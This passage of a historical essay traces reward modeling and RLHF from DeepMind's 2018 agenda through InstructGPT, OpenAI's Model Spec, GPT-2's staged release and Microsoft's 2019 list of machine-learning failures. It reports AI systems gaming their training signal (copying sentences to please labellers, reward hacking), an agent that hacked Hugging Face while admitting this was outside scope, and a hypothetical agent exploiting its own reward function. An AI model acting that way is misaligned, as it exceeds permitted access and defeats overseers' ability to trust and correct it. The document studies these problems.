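*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues, measured the same rise and fall more systematically, using a fixed model in place of human judges. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the fixed model's score first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the range in which the true reward falls as the learned reward rises, and treats it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law. The penalty keeps a model out of that range if engineers choose β well, but it does not correct the reward model's mistakes.

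### DeepMind's agenda of 2018

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made reward modeling the centre of a plan for alignment as a whole. They asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". The behaviours they wanted to prevent included interfering with an off switch, cheating when nobody is watching, escaping containment and building other agents to help. People can recognise all of these as unwanted, so a sufficiently accurate reward model would penalise them. They called this a "one-stop solution" to problems that come from giving an agent the wrong incentives.

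The plan depended on the assumptions that a machine could learn people's intentions accurately enough and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. The second lets people train systems to do things they cannot do themselves.

Leike and colleagues proposed using trained agents to help people evaluate results too complicated to judge unaided. A person assessing a long computer program, for example, might rely on one agent to look for security holes and another to explain what each part does. The proposal addressed the problem of scalable oversight, but it works only if the helpers are trustworthy.

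In their agenda, Leike and colleagues also considered what companies would accept. They argued that an aligned agent should cost no more to train and perform no worse than any other, since otherwise developers would have a reason to build unaligned ones. They aimed for a "minimal viable product", a term from the software business, and for systems demonstrably more aligned than existing ones, whereas MIRI had wanted a formal theory first.

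The agenda dealt with one agent and one user. It left out questions about whose preferences an agent should follow and how to weigh one person's preferences against another's, "despite their obvious importance". A company selling a model to thousands of customers would have to answer those questions in some way, even if only by deciding whom to hire as labellers.

### Copied sentences and a flipped sign

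Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2, the company's language model at the time. They gave a safety reason, that people would use natural language to explain complicated goals to machines, and a capability reason, that feedback could correct mistakes that ordinary training on examples left in place.

Training on human feedback worked well for style. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's cheerful continuations of a story to the original model's 88% of the time. For summaries of Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons, and labellers preferred the model's versions to human-written ones 96% of the time.

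That figure was misleadingly good because the model mostly copied whole sentences, 98% of the time for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the labellers' instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. Labellers could also check quickly for copied text, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some did little else. The model had learned to produce what the labellers rewarded, not the kind of summary the researchers wanted.

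On another occasion, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would probably have produced nonsense, but with both reversed, the model wrote fluent text that was as bad as possible by the labellers' standards. Their instructions were to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model wrote only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that a labeller could stop a training run.

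Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, treated the copying mainly as a problem of managing labellers. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and checked how often their judgements matched the researchers' own. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

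A model trained on human feedback, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage arose because the feedback models had learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their scores by about five percentage points.

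Stiennon and colleagues described their work as partly a response to long-term concerns about misalignment. They wrote that an invented fact in a summary does little harm and is easy to catch, but that more powerful systems would probably make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. The same results could appeal to a product manager for a simpler reason, because human feedback had improved the summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size.

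### InstructGPT

By then OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When asked in French for a short story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues tried to fix this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts as examples for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 comparisons, so this was much faster than judging one pair at a time. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier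 versions of the model on OpenAI's website.

Labellers preferred the resulting models, called InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt to help it follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

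Ouyang and colleagues checked whether InstructGPT's advantage depended on the labellers who had produced its training data or on test prompts that suited the model. Labellers who had produced none of that data had much the same preferences as those who had, and the models ranked in the same order on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it had no such advantage without that request, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. Ouyang and colleagues said that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. The labellers had put helpfulness to the user first during training, and gave priority to truth and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

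InstructGPT also tended to hedge. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it said there was no clear answer, then offered several theories, including that eating a sock helps the brain to leave its meditative state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged because they had instructed labellers to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty.

### Why product teams wanted it

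The method resolved the customers' most common complaint, and the company could measure the improvement. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training, and asked labellers whether each output would suit a customer assistant. Standard academic tests would have been a poor guide because they favour classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' use, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57%.

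Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. A small model that customers like as much as a large one is also much cheaper to run.

Feedback training made the models worse at some academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Alignment researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the feedback training. They argued that companies might not adopt a method with a high tax, a concern Leike and colleagues had raised in 2018. In this case, the method gave customers a better product, so the company faced little conflict between safety and sales.

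### Forty contractors

The 2018 agenda had set aside the question of whose preferences to use. Ouyang and colleagues answered it for their own models, writing that InstructGPT followed the preferences of a specific group "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

The labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but most comparisons had only one judge, to save money, so many disagreements went undetected. The prompts reflected what customers wanted, and the early customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees and so favoured people they knew. Ouyang and colleagues added that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people might not want.

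*Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical study of these systems, adds that OpenAI shaped the labellers as well as the model. It quotes the passage about onboarding labellers and writing detailed instructions for each task, and comments that the passage "could have been written about the language model itself". The comparison is apt up to a point. Labellers needed some training, because their unsupervised shortcuts in 2019 had produced a model that copied. But this training meant that the preferences in the data were partly OpenAI's own, which Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged.

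### How "alignment" came to mean a stage of training

Leike and colleagues had already broadened the meaning MIRI gave "aligned" to cover any agent that follows its user's intentions. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used "misalignment" for the gap between imitating human summaries and writing good ones, which is a fault in a training objective and does not involve a dangerous machine.

Ouyang and colleagues needed a definition of alignment they could measure. They called the definition "a vague and confusing topic" and settled on models that are helpful, honest and harmless, then narrowed each term to something they could test. Because nobody can inspect a model's beliefs, they measured truthfulness on certain questions instead of honesty. Judging whether an output might do harm required too much speculation, so labellers recorded whether it contained violence, for example, or insulted a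 protected group. The main measure was how often labellers preferred an output. The team's name also changed, from OpenAI's "Reflection team" in the 2020 paper to its "Alignment team" in the 2022 paper.

A company could now say it had aligned a model and mean that it had finished a particular stage of training. In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) described alignment as "a set of techniques now in broad use" at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and complained of a "terminological confusion" between alignment in this everyday sense and safety. They argued that people needed guarantees of safety, which training on human preferences cannot provide. Their proposal to derive ethical behaviour from logic with the help of theorem provers was largely a research plan, but their complaint does not depend on it.

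Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, also objects to the wider meaning. An AI system might follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and these can conflict. If people decide what was "intended" only after something has gone wrong, they can call almost any harm misalignment, and the claim becomes impossible to test. Großmann wants people to fix the target in advance.

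The narrow usage has the advantage of producing claims that someone can check, such as "labellers prefer this model 85% of the time". The agenda of 2014 offered nothing comparable. But problems arise when people use the result of the narrow test to support a claim in the wider sense. A reader who knew the movement's writing could take "we aligned the model" to mean that it would not deceive its operators or resist correction, and the labellers had not tested for either.

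### Safety success or faster product

Ouyang and colleagues thought they had shown that alignment research was worth doing. They wrote that earlier work had consisted mostly of theory and small artificial experiments, whereas theirs improved systems that customers were using and let them learn quickly which ideas failed. Several plans for aligning superhuman systems also rely on training with human feedback, so experience with it could be useful later. They acknowledged that by working on current systems they were "not directly facing" the problems that arise only with superhuman ones.

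The opposing view is that safety researchers improved the product and so hastened the technology they feared. Much of the evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's papers. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues named improving capability as a motive for their work. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues reported that training on human feedback had made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size had. They concluded that spending on alignment was currently a better investment than training larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers cared about. A business with no interest in safety could have acted on that conclusion to increase sales.

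How much the method sped things up depends on what would have happened without it. Böhm and colleagues also trained a summariser on human ratings in 2019, at the same time as OpenAI. In 2021, two other groups taught models to follow instructions by training them on public collections of language tasks, without human comparisons. But when OpenAI trained GPT-3 on those collections, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the resulting models nearly four times out of five. Models that follow instructions would almost certainly have reached the market anyway, though probably somewhat later and in a cruder form. This evidence doesn't show how much the method affected the pace of AI as a whole.

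OpenAI then used a version of the method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Kornai and colleagues observed that public access to ChatGPT had turned AI safety from a speculative issue for a few researchers into a public concern on the level of global warming. ChatGPT therefore increased both commercial pressure and attention to the danger, which makes the net effect on safety even harder to judge.

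There is clearer evidence that the original problem remained open. Training on human comparisons rewards answers that a judge approves of, and a model can earn approval by being right or merely seeming right. The movement feared a system capable enough to exploit that difference on purpose. OpenAI had published findings about misalignment before, and on 16 September 2026 it added a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in its own models. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the previous six months.

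Großmann cites a more serious case, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued, giving as its reasons that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. That agent failed even by the modest standard of 2018, since it could state what its users intended but did something else.

### Training methods in 2026

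Großmann lists human-feedback training and two related methods as the modern approaches. One of these, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, uses written principles to generate the feedback, so people write the rules instead of judging every pair of outputs.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the ideal result of training, in which a reply's probability is proportional to ρ · e^(r/β). Solving that formula for the reward gives r = β log(π/ρ), plus a constant that is the same for every reply to a given prompt. The constant disappears when one reward is subtracted from another, so engineers can put the expression straight into the loss for a comparison:

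−log σ(β log[π(preferred)/ρ(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/ρ(rejected)])

Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the rejected one. The expression inside σ is then 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% chance that a person would choose the preferred reply. Further training pushes the two probabilities apart until the predictions fit the human comparisons.

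DPO is simpler to run, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall in quality without a reward model. Großmann points out that all these methods extrapolate from a limited set of preferences, examples or principles to situations they don't cover.

OpenAI has also tried to consult people beyond its contractors. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the public document that describes the behaviour it wants. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not. The respondents were a better sample than 40 contractors, but OpenAI still chose the questions and decided which objections to accept.

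### The Model Spec of October 2026

The Model Spec is a public document that does part of what the labellers' instructions did in 2022. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced an earlier version, which covered topics ranging from when to refuse a request to when to use bullet points. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI dropped much of the advice on style and reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

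OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement where their instructions run out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company presents the revision as part of its work on "value alignment", the phrase that MIRI had shortened in 2014. The revised spec is based on faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within what developers allow. This order, with the company first, explicitly answers the question that the 2018 agenda had postponed.

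Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. But some of the new passages are directly relevant to the weaknesses of human-feedback training. One warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which labellers tend to reward when they make quick comparisons. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model should point out that the user may regret it, but should not treat its prediction of that regret as the user's decision.

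A new section in a leading company's description of its product also requires the model to support oversight, correction and attempts to shut it down, and to report signs of its own misalignment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had mentioned this subject only in a parenthesis.

Other changes went the opposite way. The principle about controlling side effects, another of the 2016 problems, moved from the highest level of authority to one that users can override, although this may make little practical difference. The earlier text listed "misaligned goals" and "execution errors" as separate sources of risk. The new text combines them as failures that originate with the model, but Mowshowitz would have kept them separate. The distinction matters to engineers because greater skill helps a model that makes mistakes but makes one with the wrong goal more dangerous.

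OpenAI says that its current models do not fully meet the new Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods to help them learn the Spec's principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

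## The staged release of GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI would normally have given away its language model GPT-2, but it held most of the model back for fear of misuse. That decision is a test of the cynical view that companies took up only the safety concerns that also helped them sell products. The spread of human-feedback training fits that view, since it happened partly because customers liked the results.

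### The Charter

OpenAI had written in its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Clark (2018) presented the Charter to Congress the same month.

Much of the Charter follows the movement's arguments. OpenAI feared that the last stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. A project might qualify if it had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI also said that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. The Charter therefore gave OpenAI reasons both to build the strongest models and to keep them private.

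AI researchers usually upload their code and trained models with their papers so that others can check and build on the work. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, Elon Musk called wide access to AI the best defence against its misuse. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, found that in 2018 no prominent laboratory besides OpenAI was publicly arguing for less openness.

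### Four models in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model generated a continuation with an invented but plausible expert, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. It often took several tries to get a good sample.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on 14 February and warned that it could be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, produce fake or abusive social media posts, and generate spam. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but not the full model, its training code or its data. The company called this an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that fewer would do so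 at first, giving the field time to discuss the matter.

The phrase "staged release" did not appear until May, as MIT Technology Review noted. By then OpenAI was planning to release larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
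| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Researchers at Cornell asked people whether news stories written with GPT-2 were credible. In one group 72% said yes, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had picked the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In its August post releasing the third GPT-2 model, OpenAI reported that such results had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

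By November, Cornell researchers had credibility scores out of 10 for three sizes of GPT-2: 6.07 for the medium model, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model, but the evidence for it is thin. According to the methods appendix of *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the researchers surveyed people on a different date for each model, so the 0.19 difference could partly reflect who happened to answer. Comparing each model only with the one before also makes the increases look small, although the score rose by 0.84 from the medium model to the largest.

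OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts are human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one in eleven would be. OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy, and that websites would have to combine detection with human judgement and information about where a text came from.

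The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that they could produce propaganda for each ideology. Outside such tests, OpenAI found people discussing how to use the model for spam and phishing, but it found "no strong evidence of misuse". It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and nobody can monitor how people use a model they have downloaded.

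### Misuse and alignment

A version of GPT-2 that writes convincing propaganda for a propagandist is doing what its user intends, so the harm is not a failure of alignment in the looser sense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had left out such misuse. Shevlane quotes the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow, who in 2016 called misuse by people the most important issue in AI safety and the movement's focus on a machine's goals "dangerously limited".

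Both concerns gave researchers reason to question what they should publish. In 2018 academics at Oxford and Cambridge and their co-authors, including OpenAI staff, published a report on malicious uses of AI in which they asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings. The movement also worried that published methods could help others build more capable systems, leaving less time to make those systems safe. That year MIRI decided to publish less, largely because it feared that its work might "spark capability advances".

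Bostrom and two colleagues had also described the "unilateralist's curse". When several groups can each release something, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. If five laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. One laboratory's restraint therefore achieves little unless the others also hold back.

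In June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 and would release his copy unless somebody changed his mind. Jack Clark called him and explained the risk of disinformation, citing Russia's campaign during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy found the call informative but still leaned towards release.

Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, who thought GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm but cared about the precedent. Shlegeris argued that laboratories would one day build much more dangerous systems and would need to be able to take their time without being mocked or overtaken. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his model private. It later turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's.

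Some OpenAI staff had reasoned the same way. A senior employee, whom Shevlane interviewed and quoted under a pseudonym, said the company withheld GPT-2 because of possible misuse but also as "a symbolic thing". The employee wanted to change publication habits early, when doing so would "seem like a big joke", because the change might be very important in five years. The February announcement described the decision as an experiment in publication norms and quoted the Charter, but it did not mention a loss of control over AI.

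### Publicity, Photoshop and open research

Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Journalists had seen the results early under an embargo, and The Next Web quotes the researcher Matt Gardner as saying he knew of no scientist with the same access. Clark replied that OpenAI wanted a conversation about how to assess such risks and who should do it. OpenAI also mentioned in the announcement that it was hiring.

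Shevlane explains that the suspicion was hard to dispel because a laboratory that calls its model newly dangerous is also calling it a breakthrough, and university researchers already felt that companies took too much credit. OpenAI's conduct a year later is some evidence against the suspicion. According to the senior employee, OpenAI delayed the paper on GPT-3, its next model, by some months and deliberately made the paper dull. It also published no blog post to introduce the paper.

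In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Zhang (2019) accepted that misuse was a fair concern but argued that secrecy was the wrong response. Zhang reasoned that restricting access makes sense for nuclear weapons, because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but that deceptive technologies lose much of their power once people know about them. In Zhang's account, Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be faked, while Photoshop has done little damage because everyone knows about it. Zhang also noted an error in OpenAI's showcase sample, which described unicorns with four horns.

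The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The comparison with Photoshop also mostly leaves out the volume of text. Spam can overwhelm even a sceptical public, and OpenAI had worried about deceptive and abusive text "at scale".

Zhang also argued that researchers who cannot run a model cannot check claims about it, and that if OpenAI stopped sharing, others might follow. The digital rights group EFF feared an arms race between corporate giants and asked OpenAI to at least give academics full access. It also objected to the term "responsible disclosure". In computer security, this usually means warning a software maker privately so that it can fix a flaw before the public hears of it, and there was no such fix for GPT-2.

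Some who argued for openness were unsure whether OpenAI was wrong. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the fast.ai website, made a case for release but left the question open. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to an end date. OpenAI never did, but it ended the delay after nine months.

OpenAI shared the larger models with four universities and institutes, but this gave outside researchers too little access. A team at the University of Washington found OpenAI's terms so restrictive that it built its own model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

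### The copies

The Washington team, working with the Allen Institute for AI, took about two months to build Grover, a model specialised in fake news. The team did not release the largest version to the public, but sent it to researchers who asked by email, after the lead author looked up their names. The team had found that a version of Grover was good at spotting Grover's own output, and argued that withholding such models would leave defenders unprepared.

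In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy about as capable as the full GPT-2. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, and a senior employee at the company admitted that the two earlier releases contributed to the decision.

The students had used about $500,000 worth of computing, though Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for less than $10,000. Google's cloud division provided the computing for free, and had also given Leahy about $43,000 worth. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted to show off its chips, which for a while were the easiest way to train such models. Google also asked the students to release their model quietly.

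Shevlane estimates that staged release delayed a malicious user's access to a comparable model by four to seven months, a short time but longer than critics who called the delay futile had predicted. Several companies cooperated. Hugging Face, a company committed to open source, waited for OpenAI before releasing larger versions, and so did the Israeli company AI21, which thought the danger was exaggerated. Nvidia published the code for a model five times as large but kept the trained model private. The senior employee attributed this to fear of bad press. Withholding the model did little harm to Nvidia's business, because the company sells chips and gains when other people train models.

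The cynical reading therefore does not explain the decision of February 2019. OpenAI gave up goodwill among researchers for a precaution that no sales depended on. But GPT-2 was not yet a product, so the precaution lost the company no sales, and the episode cannot show what OpenAI would have done if caution had cost it revenue.

### Publication norms

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and other groups together, held a dinner with OpenAI in March 2019 to discuss adding a check for malicious uses to companies' reviews of papers. The guests did not agree, though one senior manager left intending to consider it. Over the next year, Google, Microsoft and Facebook each withheld a model or part of one, at least partly because of the risks.

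Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, reviewed five years of model releases in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) and found that closed and limited releases became more common after GPT-2, especially for large companies' most powerful models. Caution is one explanation, but keeping a model private also keeps it from competitors, and Solaiman warns that this concentrates power in a few firms.

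In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", as Vice reported. It had published GPT-2's size and described how it was trained. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the later secrecy was due to safety concerns.

In 2026 OpenAI replaced the Charter's principles with new ones. *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* finds that the new version contains fewer commitments by the company and more recommendations to everyone else. However, OpenAI does write that it may at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which leaves room to restrict access again.

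### Access through an interface

OpenAI offered GPT-3 to customers in June 2020 through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text to the model, which stays on OpenAI's computers, and receives a reply. Staff had built the interface for their own experiments, then realized that it might work as a product. Microsoft had invested $1 billion the year before, and the senior employee recalled "a slight incentive to try and make some money".

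The interface was also a better safeguard than staged release. OpenAI could monitor customers, limit their use and cut them off, but it could not recall a downloaded copy of GPT-2. In early 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had released an open equivalent. Shevlane attributes this mainly to the cost of training such a large model. Hosting a model does not guarantee control over it, however. In 2022, Stability AI's image generator leaked 12 days after the company put it online.

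The product may have worsened the larger danger that the movement worried about. Although the GPT-3 paper was dull, customers' demonstrations made the model famous within weeks. Leahy, by then a full-time researcher, thought OpenAI had done something extremely dangerous by showing everyone that simply building bigger models worked.

AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* describes how OpenAI also harmed researchers when it withdrew Codex, a model many had used in their studies, with less than a week's notice. Those researchers could no longer repeat their own experiments.

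Access through an interface suits a business better than any other part of the GPT-2 experiment, and it has lasted best. In 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell their leading models this way. According to index.vn, OpenAI calls "iterative deployment" a long-held strategy in its new principles, reasoning that society has to come to terms with each level of capability in turn. OpenAI had given much the same reason for staged release, but a delay between product launches now means lost sales.

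### Documents issued with each model

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 with a model card, a short document describing the model's known problems. The card drew on in-house tests for gender, racial and religious bias, which OpenAI said were not comprehensive. A model card helps customers decide whether a model suits them, and it costs a company far less than delaying a release.

By 2026 these documents had grown into long safety reports, such as Google's on Gemini 4 Argon. The reports cover more of the movement's original concern than GPT-2's card did, but they are harder for readers to check. Anyone could download GPT-2 and test it against its card. Outsiders can query Argon, but they could not have found the misplaced penalty in one of Google's training runs on their own.

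## Microsoft's list of machine learning failures, 2019

In November 2019, several terms from alignment research appeared in Microsoft's security guidance. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) listed 17 ways a machine learning system can fail. Its authors worked at Microsoft and at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote the list for software developers, lawyers, policymakers and security incident responders, the staff who deal with attacks on a company's systems. Researchers had published more than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning in two years, far more than these readers could follow, and the list was meant to give them a common vocabulary. The group drafted it in 2018, then tested it with security and machine learning teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards organisations and governments. Developers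 and lawyers often mistook the new failures for familiar ones such as data theft, so the group revised the text to make the differences clearer.

### Attacks and accidents

Eleven of the 17 entries are intentional failures, which are caused by an attacker. In one, researchers copied a credit-scoring model in ten minutes by sending it 1,150 queries. The list records whether the attacker went beyond permitted access in each attack. In seven of the eleven, including the copied model, the attacker did not, so a lawyer could see that laws against unauthorised access might not apply.

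The other six are unintentional failures, in which a system that isn't under attack "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". That phrase describes OpenAI's circling boat well, but it doesn't suit a classifier that misreads a foggy photograph, because the classifier's answer is wrong.

| Unintentional failure | Definition, in short | Example | One of the five problems of 2016? |
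|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A reinforcement learning system acts in unintended ways because the stated reward differs from the true one | A link to a collection of cases | Yes |
| Side effects | A reinforcement learning system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | A robot moving a box knocks over a vase | Yes |
| Distributional shifts | A system tested in one kind of environment cannot adapt to others | Two agents that had learned to avoid lava fail when it moves | Yes |
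| Natural adversarial examples | A system misreads an input that no attacker has altered | A reference to a paper | No |
| Common corruption | A system cannot handle tilted, zoomed or noisy images | Fog, noise and changes in brightness make image recognition worse | No |
| Incomplete testing | Nobody tested the system in realistic conditions | Wind knocks down a stop sign | No |

Siva Kumar and colleagues credited alignment researchers in their introduction, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and DeepMind's post on specification, robustness and assurance as earlier lists of unintentional failures. They gave no reason for leaving out safe exploration and scalable oversight. Scalable oversight may have been hard to include because it is a cause of failure rather than a failure anyone would observe.

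### Checking the examples

In the table on Microsoft's web page, five of the six examples have the wrong reference number, because the table's numbering restarts at 1 while the matching bibliography entries start at 22. An engineer who looks up the reference for reward hacking therefore finds a survey of attacks instead of Krakovna's collection of loopholes. The printable version has the right references, but neither version describes any case of reward hacking, so readers have to open the collection to learn about the boat.

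Siva Kumar and colleagues accurately report the lava example, which comes from DeepMind's gridworlds, but they leave out that the test was deliberately severe. Leike and colleagues trained their agents on only one layout, and pointed out that an agent trained on many layouts would not need to generalise very far to cope with a new one.

Newer systems handle distributional shift better. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) retested the gridworlds with language models and called distributional shift the "clearest success case". The models scored very badly before training, but their validation scores then rose along with their training scores.

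The same models did much worse in the safe exploration gridworld, which Microsoft's list omits. The agent has to cross an island to a goal worth 50 points without stepping into water, which ends the episode. It loses a point for each step, so an agent that walks into the water after 5 steps scores −5, while one that wanders for the full 100 steps scores −100. The smaller models learned to head for the water. Only one training run of the largest model reached the goal reliably enough to score about 45.

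The entry on natural adversarial examples is the weakest. It attributes the failure to "hard negative mining", but this is a way of searching for ordinary inputs that a model gets wrong and does not cause the errors. The entry also cites *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. That definition excludes natural examples, since no attacker designed them.

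For common corruption, the list cites a 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, who had been at the San Juan conference. Anyone who has used a camera in bad weather can understand their finding about fog and noise without a theory of goals or rewards.

The stop sign in the last entry also comes from Gilmer and colleagues. They were criticising security research, in which well over fifty papers had assumed an attacker who makes tiny changes to an input. They found no real product for which an attacker would need to make changes too small to see. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over without knowing any machine learning, and wind already blows signs over. Siva Kumar and colleagues kept the example but listed tiny changes to inputs first among their attacks.

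### Two entries compared with the originals

Siva Kumar and colleagues copied the vase passage word for word to describe side effects, but stopped just before Amodei and colleagues point out that a penalty for breaking vases would not protect the rest of the room. An engineer who read only this excerpt could reasonably conclude that the fix is to add the vase to the objective.

The definition of reward hacking keeps the main idea from the 2016 paper, "discrepancies between the specified reward and the true intended reward". That paper also described six general causes and ten partial remedies, which Siva Kumar and colleagues left out because they proposed no technical fixes for any failure on the list.

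Microsoft's entries also contain nothing about more capable systems, so reward hacking and a noisy photograph look like the same kind of fault. Amodei and colleagues had warned that an agent which finds an easy way to earn reward "won't be inclined to stop", and they expected reward hacking to get worse as rewards became more complicated and agents acted over longer periods.

Microsoft's list also left out a comparison with computer security, and this omission matters more for how Microsoft used the list. Amodei and colleagues opened their discussion of reward hacking with a buffer overflow, a software flaw in which a program writes data beyond the memory set aside for it. They imagined an agent that finds and exploits such a flaw in its own reward function. They described the learning system as having "an adversarial relationship with its reward function" and suggested using methods from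 computer security to isolate the two.

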